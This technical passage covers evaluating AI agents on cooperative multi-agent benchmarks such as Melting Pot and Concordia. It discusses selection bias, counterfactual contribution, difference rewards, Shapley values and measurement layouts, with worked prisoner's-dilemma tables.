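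The top agent in a large field needs extra scrutiny because it has probably had some luck. If 25 equally good agents each play 20 runs, the one that finishes first will appear, on average, 0.13 better than it is. Dropping extreme runs, as in the interquartile-mean check on the Melting Pot scores, limits the effect of outliers but doesn't remove this bias. The evaluator can remove it by testing the leaders again and counting only the new runs. Concordia's organisers retested their finalists but also changed the partners, so chance is only one possible explanation for the new order.

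### What the partner would have got from someone else

Even a perfectly precise average score may mostly reflect how the partners behave. According to *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, 5 of the 22 public scenarios had background players that either always cooperated or did nothing. In one, set in Territory: Rooms, the focal agents visited residents who did nothing, so a visitor could claim plenty of walls without any cooperative skill.

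An evaluator can measure what an agent contributed by replacing it with a reference agent, keeping the partner the same and comparing the results. In the dilemma example, a partner that always cooperates averages 1.5 with a reference agent that acts at random, 3 with a cooperator and 0 with a defector. Compared with the random agent, the cooperator raises the partner's payoff by 1.5 and the defector lowers it by 1.5. The agents' own payoffs rank in the opposite order, with 5 for the defector, an average of 4 for the random agent and 3 for the cooperator.

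The next table shows the partner's average payoff with each agent, and in brackets the difference from the random agent.

| Partner | With a random agent | With a constant cooperator | With a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.5 | 3 (+1.5) | 0 (−1.5) |
| Copies the last move | 2.25 | 3 (+0.75) | 1 (−1.25) |
| Always defects | 3 | 5 (+2) | 1 (−2) |

The cooperator gets the most credit when it gives in to a defector. The evaluator should keep results with hostile partners separate, as with the partners' raw returns.

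This comparison is also useful in the Bargaining Table, another game in the study by Aharon and colleagues. Two players who can't communicate are shown a board with several disks of different value, and each player assigns every disk to either themselves or the other player. If both assign a disk to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of its value. Two players who assign disks at random would each earn 15 per cent of the total value on average.

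The researchers matched the choices of two models with recorded choices by people, so the people couldn't react to the model they faced. With no special instructions, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both averaged 28.5 points, but the smaller model left its human partners with 18.8 points and the larger one left them with 32.0. A score based on the models' own payoffs would be the same for both, although partners earned 70 per cent more with the larger model.

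The choice of replacement sets the zero point. With a constant defector as the replacement, the cooperator's effect on a cooperative partner is +3 and the defector's is 0. With a constant cooperator, the effects are 0 and −3. The gap is 3 either way, so the choice can't change the ranking of agents that meet the same partners, but it does determine whether an agent appears helpful or harmful.

The choice of replacement can also change the ranking if agents meet different partners. Suppose one defector met a constant cooperator and another met a copier. If the replacement is a defector, both have an effect of 0. If it is a random agent, the first has an effect of −1.5 and the second −1.25, although they behaved identically. A sensible replacement is the agent that would otherwise fill the position, such as a simple baseline agent.

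### Dividing credit within a group

Researchers who train teams of agents face the same problem, because a team's result doesn't show which member produced it. Around 2000, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed the *difference reward*, which is the group's result minus the result it would have had if one agent were replaced by a default and everyone else's actions stayed the same.

Keeping the others' actions fixed can miss an agent's influence on them. Suppose a cooperator plays the dilemma example with a partner that copies its moves. They earn 6 in total per round. If we replace the cooperator with a defector but keep the partner's recorded moves, the total is 5, so the cooperator's contribution appears to be 1. If we rerun the game with the defector instead, the partner starts defecting too, and the total falls to 2. The contribution is then 4, most of which comes from keeping the partner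 cooperative. Evaluators should therefore rerun the game whenever they can.

Difference rewards also fail when agents can stand in for each other. Suppose two agents clean the river in Cleanup, and either one alone could keep it clean enough for the group to pick 100 apples. If neither cleaned, no apples would grow. Removing one agent changes nothing, so each gets a difference reward of 0. If both cleaners are needed, removing either one loses the group all 100 apples, so each gets a reward of 100 and the two rewards add up to 200.

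The Shapley value gives each cleaner 50 in both cases. It is the amount a member adds to the result on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. The members' values always add up to the total gain.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, call the Shapley value the canonical tool for measuring contributions to a team, but note that it takes a lot of computation. An evaluator needs the result for every possible subgroup. Seven players in Cleanup form 128 subgroups, counting the empty one, and 16 players in Allelopathic Harvest form 65,536. At 80 runs per subgroup, Allelopathic Harvest would need more than five million runs. Approximation methods reduce this number.

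In most mixed-motive games, a position can't stay empty, so calculating the Shapley value also requires a replacement for each player who has not yet joined. The table shows how the Shapley value divides the total payoff in the dilemma example between players A and B under two different replacements.

| Outcome | Replacement defects: A, B | Replacement acts at random: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2, 2 | 0.75, 0.75 |
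| A defects, B cooperates | 0, 3 | −0.75, 1.25 |
| Both defect | 0, 0 | −1.25, −1.25 |

In the second outcome, the total is 2 when defectors replace both players. Restoring B raises it to 5 whether or not A is present, and restoring A never changes it. The Shapley value therefore credits B with the whole gain of 3 and A with none. Unlike the sum or the minimum, it distinguishes the exploiter, A, from the victim, B.

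But B gets more credit when A exploits it than when A cooperates, under either replacement. An evaluator who ranked agents by their Shapley values would favour those that never defend themselves. The Shapley value helps identify who produced a gain, but it isn't a good measure of how well an agent chose its partners or protected itself.

### How measurement layouts work

Scenarios differ in how much cooperation they require. An evaluator who knows what each scenario demands can check where an agent gains and loses points. Measurement layouts do this with a statistical model that infers an agent's abilities from its scores and tags describing each scenario's demands.

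In the model that Tešić and colleagues applied to the Melting Pot contest, each tag is either present or absent. An entry has one ability for each of seven tags, and a *base chance* that applies when a tag is absent. All of these are numbers between 0 and 1. The model predicts a score in two steps:

1. For each of the seven tags, take the entry's ability if the scenario has the tag, and its base chance if not.
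2. Multiply the seven numbers together.

Because the model multiplies, strength in one ability doesn't cancel out weakness in another. Fitting the model finds the ability levels that best explain the entry's actual scores, along with a range of plausible values for each ability. Tešić and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

The table uses the published estimates for two entries, one each from the teams labelled 1 and 4.

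| Entry | Base chance | Reciprocity | Predicted score with no tags | Predicted score with reciprocity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 0.837 | 0.416 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Team 4 | 0.806 | 0.834 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Team 1's entry does better than Team 4's when a scenario has none of the seven tags, but the reciprocity tag halves Team 1's predicted score and puts Team 4's entry ahead. A plain average over all scenarios would not show this difference, and the winner would depend on how many scenarios called for reciprocity.

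Tešić and colleagues describe the base chance as the probability of success when no demands are present. But in that case their formula predicts the base chance raised to the seventh power, so small differences in the base chance change the prediction a lot. The predicted score is 0.32 for a base chance of 0.85 and 0.15 for one of 0.76.

### Ability profiles in Melting Pot

The Melting Pot organisers had themselves fitted an earlier layout, with four abilities for the contest's four substrates and four more for acting as a resident, acting as a visitor, defence and flexibility. All the entries they analysed had low estimates for the prisoner's dilemma arena and Allelopathic Harvest, while the estimates for Cleanup varied widely. Judging by the individual results in *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, the layout's average squared error on unseen cases was about half that of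 predicting each entry's mean. A standard machine-learning method halved the error again, but it doesn't produce a profile of abilities.

Tešić and colleagues replaced these broad categories with more specific demands, such as forgiveness and following conventions. They reported profiles only for entries where the layout explained more than a quarter of the variation in test scores. Three findings stand out:

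- Entries with higher scores had significantly higher base chances.
- Some lower-scoring entries had more ability in reciprocity, in following conventions and in treating newcomers well.
- Entries didn't differ significantly in teaching, forgiveness or coping with time pressure.

Tešić and colleagues consider it plausible that leading entries gained much of their advantage in scenarios that didn't reward cooperation. This would fit the purpose of the winning team's rules, but the base chance is weaker evidence for it than it looks.

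The organisers originally tagged 16 demands, but some always appeared together, which left 13 distinct patterns. Tešić and colleagues kept only the seven that went with lower scores, reasoning that a demand should make a scenario harder. A scenario can therefore have none of the seven tags and still require one of the six demands they dropped. An entry that met those demands well would get a high base chance of cooperating.

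The researchers also left the substrates out of the model because they had too little data. If a tag occurs mostly in one substrate, the model can't distinguish a lack of that ability from difficulty with that game. Each scenario supplied up to 16 data points, each an average of five runs, and the researchers don't appear to have kept a scenario's data points together when they set aside a fifth of the data to test the model's accuracy. Good predictions may therefore show only that an entry does about as well in a familiar scenario as it did before.

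The finding about reciprocity is less vulnerable to the first problem, since reciprocity is one of the seven. The finding shows at least that the contest's ranking can differ from the ranking by this estimated ability.

### Capability tags in Concordia

The Concordia organisers tagged their substrates before the contest began, so no team's result could influence the tags. They then estimated how each tag affected scores. Nearly all the tags for cooperative capabilities had a negative effect, and those for persuasion, convention following, negotiation, coordination and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

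Smith and colleagues also fitted measurement layouts to the agents' scores. Persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the baseline agent. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. As in Melting Pot, the layouts used only tags associated with lower scores, but this time they included the substrates. The layouts predicted scores about as well as a simple linear model, and for some agents every model did worse than predicting the agent's average.

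The separate effects of the tags are uncertain because the organisers list tags by substrate, and average scores from five substrates can't determine the effects of eight tags. Coordination, hidden information and social networks all appear only in Pub Coordination, so the scores can't separate their effects. Convention following appears only in Reality Show. Persuasion appears in every substrate except Haggling, so its estimated effect is largely a comparison between haggling over fruit and the other four substrates. The statistical model still produces an estimate for each tag, but where the scores can't separate the effects, the estimates depend on the model's starting assumptions.

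### Does a harder scenario mean a valid score?

Smith and colleagues argue that we should expect lower scores in tagged scenarios if the benchmark successfully tests cooperation. That is correct, but scores could also be lower for other reasons. A scenario that requires persuasion tends to have longer conversations, which a small language model may fail to follow. It may also have more players, or co-players who prevent anyone from reaching the theoretical maximum.

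Even if the tags are accurate, the total score can reward the wrong agent. Suppose a test based on the dilemma example has three scenarios. In two of them the partner always cooperates, and in the third it copies the agent's last move. Only the third has a reciprocity tag. The table shows long-run payoffs divided by 5, the highest possible payoff.

| Agent | Two untagged scenarios | Tagged scenario | Average of all three |
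|---|---|---|---|
| Constant defector | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.73 |
| Copier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The tag halves the two agents' average score, from 0.8 to 0.4. The organisers would take this as a sign that the test measures cooperation, yet the constant defector wins. The tagged scenario does measure something relevant, and a measurement layout would give the defector a low ability in reciprocity. The problem is the total score, which also counts what the defector took from the generous partners.

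Dropping every tag that raises scores, as was done for both sets of layouts, can cause the reverse mistake. Scores may be higher in scenarios that demand cooperation because the partners signal their intentions clearly or reward cooperation well. These scenarios may still test cooperation well, but dropping their tags removes them from the list of demands.

An evaluator can test the score more directly by entering agents whose behaviour is already known. If a constant defector or a random agent finishes above a copier, the score doesn't measure cooperation, whatever the tags show. Entering several such agents would also show which scenarios cause the problem.

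Another option is to change one demand and keep the substrate the same. The public Melting Pot scenarios come close to this. In one version of Cleanup, the focal agents visit an altruistic population, and in another, residents who reciprocate but start out suspicious. An agent that relies on others to clean should do much worse in the second version, while one that does its share of the cleaning should lose less. Each agent's drop is better evidence than the average drop, because a scenario that is harder for an unrelated reason should lower both agents' scores.
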